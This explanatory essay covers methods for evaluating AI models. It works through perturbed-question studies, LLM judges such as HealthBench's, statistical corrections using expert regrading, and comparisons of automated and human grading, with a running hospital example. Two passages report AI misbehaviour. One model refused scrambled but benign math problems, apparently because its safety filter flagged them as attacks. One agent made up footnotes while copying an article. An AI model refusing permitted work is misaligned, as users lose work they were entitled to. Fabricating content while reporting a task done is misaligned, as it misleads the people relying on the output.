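A person might notice that rotating the parabola has the same effect as reflecting it in the line *y* = −√3*x*, because the parabola is symmetrical. The crossing point lies on that line, so the only equation left to solve is *x*² + √3*x* − 4 = 0. On a harder problem about random lines across a hexagon, the human solution builds up from triangles to rectangles to the hexagon, but Grok 4 used a quadruple integral. The author concluded that Grok 4, like other models, tended to use long calculation rather than insight, and had improved mainly by calculating more reliably.

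Grok 4 failed all ten attempts at a 2024 olympiad problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters, where calculation didn't help. In several attempts it gave the right number, three, which would count as correct in a question grid, but its strategy doesn't work if two monsters are diagonally next to each other.

Grok 4's searches of the research literature impressed the mathematicians most. Naskręcki found its justifications "full of gaps", and Panova noticed that it often tried proof by induction whether or not the method suited the problem. On one problem from her own research, Grok 4 found formulas that even experts might not know and then miscalculated the answer.

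The printed solutions are good evidence that Grok 4 solved those problems by calculation. The evidence that models generally prefer calculation is weaker. The author bases that claim on dozens of solutions from several models but calls it subjective. The study includes no count of how many solutions relied on calculation, and it had no second reader. Some of the problems were also chosen because leading models often failed them. Every leading model got the parabola problem right, so a preference for calculation is a weakness only where calculation doesn't work.

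The pattern soon appeared again in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), which examined experimental models from Google and OpenAI that had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. On the first problem, the models wrote paragraphs of algebra for a step that a standard human solution covers in a sentence. This is modest support for the pattern, because the same author was already looking for it. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* similarly attributed the model's FrontierMath results to background knowledge and complex computation.

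Models have improved greatly since then. *Vibe Reasoning* reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved the sixth olympiad problem with some human guidance and the ability to run code. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra, working alone, solved seven of First Proof's ten research problems. The 2025 verdict that models write poor proofs is therefore out of date. The finding about style may still hold, because a correct proof can be one long calculation, but checking this would require reading current models' proofs.

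### Looking for a weak cell

Finding the lowest-scoring cell in a grid, without reading any of the model's answers, is not a reliable way to diagnose a weakness, because a cell can score lowest by chance. If a model's true accuracy is 80 per cent in all 24 of the hospital's cells, and each cell has 25 questions, there is about a 68 per cent chance that at least one cell will score 64 per cent or less.

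Wrong answer keys can also lower a cell's score, so the hospital should first recheck the keys in its weakest cell. It should then write new questions for that cell and test the model on those alone. If the score is low again, the weakness is probably real. The cause could still be the pharmacology, longer records or an unusual answer format, and the hospital can't tell which unless the grid varies these separately.

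### Changing one feature of a question

An evaluator can separate such causes by changing one feature of a question and keeping everything else the same. Researchers were adding irrelevant sentences to GSM8K problems by 2023, but *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made altered questions well known. The team, mostly at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the resulting 5,000 questions than on the originals, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did.

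The team also added clauses that shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|
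| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. Later work has cast doubt on both sets of results.

The first objection is statistical. There are only 100 original questions, so a score of 88 per cent on them has a margin of error of more than six points, about as large as many of the drops. Desi Ivanova and colleagues made this kind of argument in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an article on the ICLR conference's blog. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the score on the originals as exact, but they concede in an appendix that, under Ivanova's assumptions, the drops from new names and numbers are not statistically significant.

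In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models with a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The other twelve may have real drops that 100 original questions are too few to detect, but the uniform decline in the first study now looks doubtful.

They also found that the new questions contained larger numbers than the originals. For each question, they added up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so 12 counts for about 1.1 and 1,200 for about 3.1. After they adjusted for this total, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. At least some of the decline may therefore have come from harder arithmetic.

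Długosz and colleagues then changed the prompt to look for causes. The drop for Microsoft's phi-2 was still significant when they reworded the worked examples, but not when the model wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic. For Google's gemma-2b, the drop stopped being significant when the prompt's examples listed the given quantities first, which suggests the model had been mixing up what each number referred to. Llama 3 8B often returned nothing when the format changed. These explanations are plausible, but a drop can stop being significant without getting much smaller. A better test would compare the size of the drop under the two prompts. All 20 models are also small and now old.

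Another problem is that some of the supposedly irrelevant clauses may be relevant. Apple didn't release those questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* reports a 2026 rerun with new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable clauses, and GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them irrelevant. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers", which plausibly changes his total. On the full set, accuracy for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped much as it had in the original test. On the 117 clauses judged irrelevant, it fell by at most two points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

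This is good evidence that ambiguous questions can produce a large drop, but the filter may have removed too much. A clause that doesn't mislead GPT-5.5 is also less likely to mislead another model, so the 117 it kept may be the easiest. Claude Opus, acting as a second judge, kept 36 per cent of the clauses, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 per cent, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.32. The drop was indistinguishable from zero on both selections, which makes this less of a concern, but human judges would settle the matter better. Some of the models' errors in the original study were also plain mistakes, since the question about Oliver's kiwis didn't ask for only the large ones.

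### Altered questions and newer models

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses the same 100 problems and reports that only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when the problems included irrelevant context. Irrelevant material still lowers scores in other tests, though. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models wrote longer traces and made more mistakes when the irrelevant text resembled the question. The traces didn't get longer as the irrelevant text did, so input length probably wasn't the reason.

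Experts can alter problems in more demanding ways. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes changes that exploit mathematical conventions and unstated assumptions without changing the answer. Its published examples show that leading models can still fail on altered problems, but not how often.

A drop in accuracy on altered questions may not be a failure of reasoning, and the scores alone don't show the cause. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from the AIME competition in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and nearly always explained how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 per cent for GPT-5.4, 8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude's drop came from refusals, and Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified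 the scrambled text as an attack.

Two open-weight models, Nemotron-7B and Qwen3-30B, lost about half their accuracy. The team counted any answer that reached the 32,000-token limit as wrong, so some of that loss may reflect the extra text needed for decoding.

Altering questions and reading the model's reasoning traces can help narrow down why its reasoning fails. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) adds irrelevant objects to pictures and counts how often wrong answers mention them. Models trained to reason mentioned these objects in their wrong answers more often than the models they were trained from. The paper attributes this to models treating a distraction as evidence while they reason, which can amplify its effect. However, models that reason also tend to write longer answers, which are more likely to mention any given object in the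 picture.

### Relating success to features of the task

When tasks are too long and varied to rewrite in pairs, an evaluator can rate each task's features and check which ones are associated with failure. METR, for example, rated its tasks for AI agents by "messiness", meaning how much they resemble untidy real work. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model at the time succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half. But if messy tasks also take longer, length could explain much of the result.

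A researcher working with METR's data in 2026 tried to remove the effect of length. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula from which a model's predicted success rate on a task can be worked out as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time an expert needs for the task, *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 4 hours and *β* is 1, the predicted success rate for a 12-hour task is 25 per cent. A model that succeeds on that task half the time does 25 percentage points better than predicted. For each task, the researcher averaged this difference over four models.

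GPT-5.4 then explored each task and rated it on about 25 yes-or-no features, such as whether an agent can check its own score with little effort and whether known methods are enough. The three features the researcher had named in advance as most promising all had small effects with wide margins of error, and one effect was the opposite of what the researcher expected. Among the wider set, only whether known methods are enough had a statistically significant effect, and it was barely significant on just one of three measures.

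Several popular explanations of what agents find hard got little support here. The features could still matter, because the tasks were nearly all software work that a program can grade and may have been too similar to show an effect. Yes-or-no ratings are also crude.

Even a clear correlation would not establish a cause, because features tend to occur together. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) addresses this with generated puzzles in which a model must decide whether a set of conditions can all be true at once. Adding conditions makes a puzzle longer, but only some of them affect the answer, so the researchers varied the essential conditions and the padding separately. They also required models that answered "yes" to give values satisfying every condition, because a model could otherwise score well by answering "yes" too often.

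### From three cases to 200 pairs

Suppose one model misses a dangerous drug interaction in three of the hospital's five cases. In all three, the record mentions one of the two drugs only in the doctors' notes, not in the list of current medicines. The specialists suspect that the model relies on the list and neglects the notes. But those cases might also involve rarer drugs or longer records, and either could explain the misses.

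To find out, the team writes 200 pairs of short patient records, none based on the five patients. In one version of each pair, simvastatin is in the medicine list and paracetamol is in the notes; in the other, they are swapped. The model must choose the most dangerous of four antibiotics, and the correct answer is clarithromycin each time. The two versions are equally long. The drug in the notes is recorded as current, so the model has no good reason to ignore it. A pharmacologist answers a sample of both versions without seeing the answer key, to check that they have the same answer.

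The team should write down its prediction before running the model. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026), a study of whether AI memory systems preserve how certain a claim was, found no effect with its first ten claims, then found one with 50 new claims. The researchers realised they might have unconsciously written the new claims to produce the effect, so they wrote 60 more and published their prediction and decision rule before testing any of them.

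The hospital predicts lower accuracy when the important drug is in the notes. It will accept the prediction only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the drop is above five points. The invented results are:

| | Right with the drug in the notes | Wrong with the drug in the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the drug in the list | 130 | 42 |
| Wrong with the drug in the list | 8 | 20 |

Accuracy falls 17 points, from 86 to 69 per cent. The formula for paired questions gives a margin of error of 6.5 points, so the prediction passes.

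The location of the drug therefore affects the answer, but the model might overlook the drug in the notes or give more weight to the list. Two specialists can read the traces for the 42 pairs that the model got right only with the drug in the list, and label whether each failed answer mentions the drug. The team can then repeat the notes version, telling the model to write down every drug in the record before answering. As a control, the team can have it write down every test result instead, so that it also produces extra text before answering. If accuracy returns to about 86 per cent with the first instruction and stays near 69 per cent with the second, the model was probably overlooking the drug.

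To estimate how much this matters on the hospital's wards, staff can check a random sample of records to see how often an important drug appears only in the notes. If that happens in one record in ten, a 17-point drop on those records lowers overall accuracy by 1.7 points.

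## Extending expert judgement to a large question set

Suppose the hospital wants to know how often a model would have written a safe treatment plan for the 3,000 patients its pharmacists advised on last year. Two specialists who each spent an hour on every plan would need 6,000 hours in total. Usually, experts instead write a rubric or reference answer for each item, and a model judge uses it to grade every answer. Experts then regrade a random sample to measure how far the judge's grades differ from their own.

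### Writing criteria that a judge can apply

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is a well-known test of this kind. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, it has 5,000 simulated health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation, usually about 11, and gave each one a point value. A judge model, originally GPT-4.1, checks whether the tested model's reply meets each criterion.

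Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a free version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and has to start insulin. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why she needs insulin, 7 for telling her how to monitor her safety, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for sending her to her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. The score is the net points divided by the 22 available, so a reply that earned all 22 but invented a clinical fact would get (22 − 8)/22, or 64 per cent.

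*ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a Chinese test with 2,500 cases. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer that meets too few of them gets no credit. This prevents weak answers from getting credit for meeting a few easy criteria, but a thorough answer with one dangerous mistake could still score highly. The hospital therefore has to keep its rule that a dangerous error fails the whole plan.

Before the judge uses a rubric, specialists who didn't write it should try it on varied answers and look for cases it doesn't cover. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a rubric has a gap. Examiners for Thailand's bar examination mark each essay answer from 0 to 10 under an official regulation. In the study, three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers using that regulation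 and the same reference answers. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 among the examiners but 0.77 among the three main judges, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro.

Three answers to a question about a company director's authority account for nearly all of this difference. They reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Under the regulation, a right conclusion gets 0 or 1 if the reasoning is unusable and 7 or 8 if it is good, but it has no rule for a missing citation. The table shows average marks, calculated from the published scores.

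| | Strictest examiner | Other two examiners | Three main judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers without the decisive citation | 1.3 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| The other twelve answers | 5.5 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The judges marked the three answers much more leniently than the strictest examiner did, but a little more harshly than the other two examiners. Of the 26 models, 22 gave marks close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently marked as low as the strictest one. The three main judges were also lenient on one of the other twelve answers, giving it 7.5, 8 and 9 where the examiners had given it 5, 6 and 6.

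The alpha of 0.77 is therefore evidence that the judges agreed with one another, but not that they were right. An evaluator who picked the judge closest to the examiners' average would probably pick a lenient one, because two of the three examiners were lenient on this point. The hospital could have the same problem with a plan that avoids clarithromycin but never mentions simvastatin. Changing the judge won't settle how to grade such a plan, so the hospital's specialists should agree on a rule and add it to the rubric.

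### Choosing and instructing the judge

Judges do much better when they can compare an answer with an expert's reasoning. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) built MedThink-Bench from 500 difficult questions in ten public datasets. Ten medical experts agreed on step-by-step reasoning for each question. Twelve models then answered the questions and explained their answers, and experts and a model judge graded the explanations.

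When the judge was given the experts' reasoning, its grades correlated with theirs at 0.68 to 0.87, depending on which model had written the explanations. Without that reasoning, the correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, and the judge was far too lenient. It gave every model an average of 82 to 91 per cent, whereas the experts' averages ranged from 45 to 76. The weakest model, Med42-70B, got 45 per cent from the experts, 48 from the judge with their reasoning and 82 from the judge without it.

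Small judges were lenient even when given the reference reasoning. When ten judges graded the same explanations, the seven larger ones gave average scores of 52 to 55 per cent and the three smallest gave 70 to 89 per cent. Rewording the judge's instructions had much less effect, with averages from 54 to 57 per cent across five versions.

Grading took the experts 3,708 minutes on average and the judge 311. The comparison leaves out the time the experts spent writing 500 sets of reasoning, so a judge saves much less time on the first model graded than on later ones.

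Long answers are harder to judge because one bad step can ruin them. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Gemini Deep Think was only 50 per cent accurate at grading olympiad proofs, although it had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In the paper's method, a model splits a proof into short parts, each with its assumptions and conclusion, and checks each part separately.

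They tested it on 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected, and on 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch in which experts had marked 24 errors. At any share of false alarms among its warnings, the method found more errors than a judge that read the whole proof at once. Repeating the check and rejecting a proof if any run finds an error catches more mistakes but also raises more false alarms.

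The hospital can test its judge in a similar way. The specialists take 40 good plans, add one dangerous error to each, such as a full dose for a patient with failing kidneys, and count how many of the altered plans the judge passes. They should also include the 40 unaltered plans, because a judge that fails everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the judge misses many errors, the team can have it check the plans one drug at a time.

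### Comparing the judge with the experts

OpenAI checked HealthBench's judge against physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe the data as 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of a reply and a criterion. OpenAI compared these verdicts with the judge's using a measure called macro F1. For one type of verdict, such as "not met", the F1 score is

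*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where *P* is the share of the judge's "not met" verdicts that the physicians agree with, and *R* is the share of the physicians' "not met" verdicts that the judge also gives. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is useful here because 77 per cent of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A judge that always answered "met" would agree with 77 per cent of them but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 had 0.71, and it agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other.

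This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out leniency. Suppose two physicians disagree on 20 per cent of replies, and each is the more lenient one half the time, so they pass the same share. A judge could also disagree with each of them on 20 per cent of replies but always be more lenient, which would make its pass rate 20 points too high. An evaluator should therefore count the judge's errors in each direction separately. The check also covered only 34 of HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, so it is weaker evidence about criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation.

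The physicians split on 22.5 per cent of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strict the physicians were overall accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation lacked important context or had ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Evaluators could therefore reduce disagreement by adding missing details to their questions, but only slightly, because missing context and ambiguous wording explain only about 3 per cent of the variation.

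A judge's apparent agreement with experts also depends on which experts the evaluator asks. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) had models write 20 laboratory recipes for ten materials. Eight researchers from three institutions scored the recipes, taking 23 minutes each on average. Kim and colleagues also separately analysed the scores from the three researchers at the institution whose staff were most confident in their own scoring.

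| | Three most confident experts | All eight experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the August version of GPT-4o | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Correlation with the November version of GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Experts' agreement on whether a recipe is feasible | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| Experts' agreement on whether the materials are suitable | 0.61 | 0.80 |

The August version looks like the better judge if the evaluator relies on the three confident experts, but the November version looks better if the evaluator includes all eight. With 20 recipes, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.55 to 0.92, so chance could explain either ranking.

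The difference on feasibility is harder to dismiss. The three experts largely agreed about which recipes would work in a laboratory, but the full panel had no common view. The three may have known more about the subject, or they may have shared the habits of their laboratory. An evaluator should recruit experts from several institutions and compare the judge with each expert, because a judge that matches one laboratory's opinions may not match another's.

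### HealthBench's later versions and scores

HealthBench has two subsets. Hard has 1,000 difficult conversations, and Consensus has 3,671 conversations scored only on the 34 shared criteria. Scores vary widely between them. In a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o scores 32 per cent on the full test, 0 on Hard and 89 on Consensus, while GPT-5 with extended reasoning scores 67, 46 and 96.

Scores can also change when someone else runs the test. Inspect Evals used a smaller judge, GPT-4o-mini, on samples of 250 conversations. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5 per cent instead of the 2 that OpenAI reported, and o1 scored 18 instead of 8. On the full test, o3's score fell from 60 to 50.5. The standard errors were about two points, so the choice of conversations is unlikely to explain the changes. The judge is the most likely cause, although other details of the runs may have differed too.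 An evaluator shouldn't compare two HealthBench scores unless they come from the same judge.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional. *Symphony outperforms OpenAI on HealthBench*, a page by Corti, which sells medical AI, describes it as 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations, with criteria that at least three physicians wrote and reviewed over three rounds. According to the Becker's article *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, physicians were trying to expose the models' weaknesses in about a third of the tasks, and OpenAI included 3.5 times the normal share of the hardest conversations. Scores on this test are therefore not estimates of how well a model handles everyday questions.

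The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the first results. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it, so the software around the model added about 11 points. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, and physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7.

These figures are shares of the available points, not of correct answers. Physicians may have lost points by writing short replies that left out some listed details. However, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a separate panel of physicians also rated replies by a later model, GPT-5.5 Instant, above those written by physicians. The judge's grading therefore can't be the only reason models do better, though OpenAI ran both comparisons.

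By September 2026, the software company Vellum had published a comparison with length-adjusted scores of 63.4 for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.6 for Claude Fable 5.1. If scores vary between tasks as much as they did in Inspect Evals' runs, each of these has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5 could be due to chance. That month, OpenAI released a similar test for mental health, which it describes in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

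### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Suppose the hospital's judge passes 68 per cent of the 3,000 plans. The specialists regrade 120 of the 3,000, drawn at random, without seeing the judge's grades. They must not use the same 120 plans to improve the judge's instructions, because its grades would then match theirs more closely on those plans than on the other 2,880.

On the 120 plans, the specialists' pass rate is 6 points lower than the judge's. The corrected estimate is

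judge's pass rate on all plans + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the sample) = 68 − 6 = 62 per cent

The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, because the random sample measures the bias. To find the margin of error, the team gives each regraded plan a difference of −1 if only the judge passed it, +1 if only the specialists did, and 0 if they agreed. If the specialists failed 13 plans that the judge had passed and passed 6 that it had failed, these differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

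√(0.4²/120 + 0.68 × 0.32/3,000) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 points

The specialists' 120 grades alone would have given a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/120), or 4.4 points. Without a judge, the specialists would have had to grade about 168 plans to reach 3.8 points, so the judge's 3,000 grades reduced the standard error only as much as about 48 more specialist grades would have.

The gain is small because the judge and the specialists disagree on about one plan in six. The correction replaces the variation in the specialists' grades (standard deviation 0.49) with the variation in the differences between the judge's grades and theirs (0.4), which is only slightly smaller. If the differences varied more than the specialists' grades, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the specialists' grades alone.

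| Change | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 3.8 points |
| The judge grades 30,000 plans instead of 3,000 | 3.7 points |
| The specialists regrade 480 plans instead of 120 | 2.0 points |
| The standard deviation of the differences falls from 0.4 to 0.2 | 2.0 points |

Having the judge grade more plans would hardly reduce the uncertainty, because nearly all of what remains comes from the 120 plans that the specialists regraded. A better judge could reduce it as much as having the specialists regrade four times as many plans, but that judge could disagree with them on only about one plan in 25.

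The team can also get slightly more from the grades it already has by giving the judge less weight:

experts' pass rate on the sample + *λ* × (judge's pass rate on all plans − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the correction above, and setting *λ* = 0 leaves out the judge's grades. The best value is roughly the covariance between the two sets of grades divided by the variance of the judge's grades. Here that is about 0.67, which lowers the standard error to 3.4 points. Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference.

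Regrading prevents a serious mistake even when it improves precision only slightly. Without it, the hospital would have reported 68 per cent, plus or minus 1.7 points, and the better estimate of 62 is far outside that range.

### Dividing the experts' time

Writing a separate rubric for each of the 3,000 patients would take 1,500 hours, at half an hour each. The hospital instead writes one rubric for all of them and gives the judge each pharmacist's original plan as a reference answer. Suppose its specialists have 100 hours in total. Writing and testing the shared rubric takes 20 hours, regrading a plan takes 15 minutes, and a full case study takes four hours, including choosing and preparing the case.

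| Rubric | Regrading | Case studies | Margin of error for the pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 80 hours (320 plans) | None | ±4.7 points |
| 20 hours | 60 hours (240 plans) | 20 hours (5 patients) | ±5.3 points |
| 20 hours | 32 hours (128 plans) | 48 hours (12 patients) | ±7.1 points |
| 40 hours | 40 hours (160 plans) | 20 hours (5 patients) | ±4.9 points if the rubric improves enough, otherwise ±6.4 |

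The first five case studies add only 0.6 points to the margin of error, and they may reveal dangers that nobody thought to put in the rubric. Seven more add another 1.8 points. The second row is a good choice if the hospital mainly needs a pass rate, but the third is better if it already knows the model isn't safe enough and wants to find out why.

The fourth row adds 20 hours of work on the rubric, which is worthwhile if it lowers the standard deviation of the differences from 0.4 to 0.3. That reduction would help as much as regrading 78 per cent more plans, since (0.4/0.3)² ≈ 1.78. To find out whether it is likely, the specialists can first regrade about 40 plans and read the ones on which they disagree with the judge. If most of the disagreements come from a gap in the rubric, the specialists should revise it and draw a new sample for the final estimate. If they have no common cause, the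 time is better spent on regrading.

The specialists should do the case studies first, so that they can add any new kind of error to the rubric before judging starts.

A judge saves less expert time when every question needs its own rubric, as in HealthBench. A specialist could grade two answers directly in the half hour it takes to write one rubric, so an evaluator who will test only one model once should skip the judge. Individual rubrics are worth the effort when many models will be tested on the same questions. Experts still need to regrade a sample of each model's answers, because a judge can be more lenient with some models than others. In MedThink-Bench, even the judge given the reference reasoning scored Med42-70B about three points above the experts' average but MedGemma-27B only one point above it.

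## When the two methods give different verdicts

Suppose a model gets 88 per cent of the hospital's questions right, but the specialists judge fewer than half of its treatment plans safe. The questions may be too easy, the specialists too strict or the patients unusually hard to treat. To find out which, the hospital has to know what changed between the two tests besides the method, and in most published comparisons several things changed at once.

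### The same code under two standards

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) offers an unusually clear comparison because it kept the models' work the same and changed only the grader. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems reported in open-source software, and automated tests determine whether a model's fix passes. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 fixes by five models, including 265 that had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one.

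METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted in the past, and the maintainers approved only 68 per cent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its fixes approved got an adjusted score of 50 per cent. On average, the adjusted scores were 24 points below the automated test scores. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and an evaluator would have blamed the models for some of the maintainers' inconsistency.

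The adjustment is rough. It relies on only 47 human fixes, so the Wilson interval for the rate at which maintainers approved them runs from 54 to 80 per cent. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. A model with 34 per cent approval could therefore have an adjusted score from 43 to 63 per cent. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which would make the 68 per cent approval rate too high.

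The maintainers rejected some fixes for poor style, which the tests were not meant to measure. They rejected others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem, which better tests could have caught. METR also had maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests. These covered 27 problems, and the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one of them. Other coding benchmarks may reject valid fixes more often. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject a different solution that works.

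METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a fix after a review, and better prompts might have solved many of the style problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate for current models. METR found weak evidence that approval rates were rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only models that were the best when released.

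### Final answers and proofs

The two methods disagreed more sharply over mathematics in the spring of 2025. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about 87 per cent on that year's AIME, where each answer is a whole number. The experts who graded the same model's USA Mathematical Olympiad proofs for *Proof or Bluff?* gave it only 25 per cent.

Most of the drop from 87 per cent on the AIME to 25 per cent on the Olympiad is probably due to the difficulty of the problems rather than to guessing on the AIME. Students use the AIME to qualify for the Olympiad, whose problems are much harder. The Open Proof Corpus gives a better estimate of the effect of grading, because it used the same problems for both standards. There, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8 per cent of its accuracy, though the versions of the model may have differed. The Olympiad scores are old, and leading models now write much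 better proofs, as First Proof's third batch showed.

### Whole freelance projects

Sometimes two tests disagree even though people graded both. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include architecture, video, game development and data analysis, and took professionals 29 hours on average. Graders compared an AI agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects, while Claude Opus 4.1 was winning or tying almost half of its comparisons with professionals in GDPval.

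The difference more likely comes from the projects, which took about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. Many required design or 3D work instead of writing and research. Human grading can't explain the difference, because both tests used a professional's work as the standard.

The team tried detailed rubrics first but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. Graders therefore judged each project as a whole and gave written reasons. Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed more than 94 per cent of the time, but chance alone could produce similar agreement. If two graders each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random, they would agree 95 per cent of the time (0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.95). The agreement supports the finding that nearly all the work failed, but it does little to show whether graders could reliably identify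 the few successes.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. The newsletter Import AI (2026), which reported the update in July, gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project in 240. The Center used stronger software around the models than in the first round, which may account for some of the improvement.

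### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, which maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, has also tested models on its own staff's work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho describes giving AI agents three tasks and forecasts when they will succeed on their first try.

| Task | Result | Ho's date for a 50 per cent chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive web page for an economic model with over 40 parameters | The page worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original's, and some features were missing | Late 2027 |
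| Write a newsletter article from survey data, with two rounds of feedback | After about 40 comments, there were still so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch AI's website | The best agent copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes | Mid-2028 |

An agent passed if Ho would want to use its work. He chose tasks he expected to be fairly hard for AI and spent only 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each one. He acknowledges that more effort might have produced better results, but he wanted to test models as he normally uses them. The agents' failures are therefore good evidence about how much of his own work he could hand over that month, but much weaker evidence about what the models could do at their best.

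Ho argues that benchmarks need tasks that are tidy and quick to grade, so they miss much of what makes real work difficult. He points out that GPT-5.2 had matched professionals on GDPval while AI's economic effects remained small. But companies can also take a long time to adopt a tool that works, so this is not strong evidence against GDPval. His description of moving the article is more convincing, because one agent couldn't copy all the text from a document, and a test with the text already in the prompt would not reveal that problem.

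The October test was larger. According to Mantell and Stewart, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

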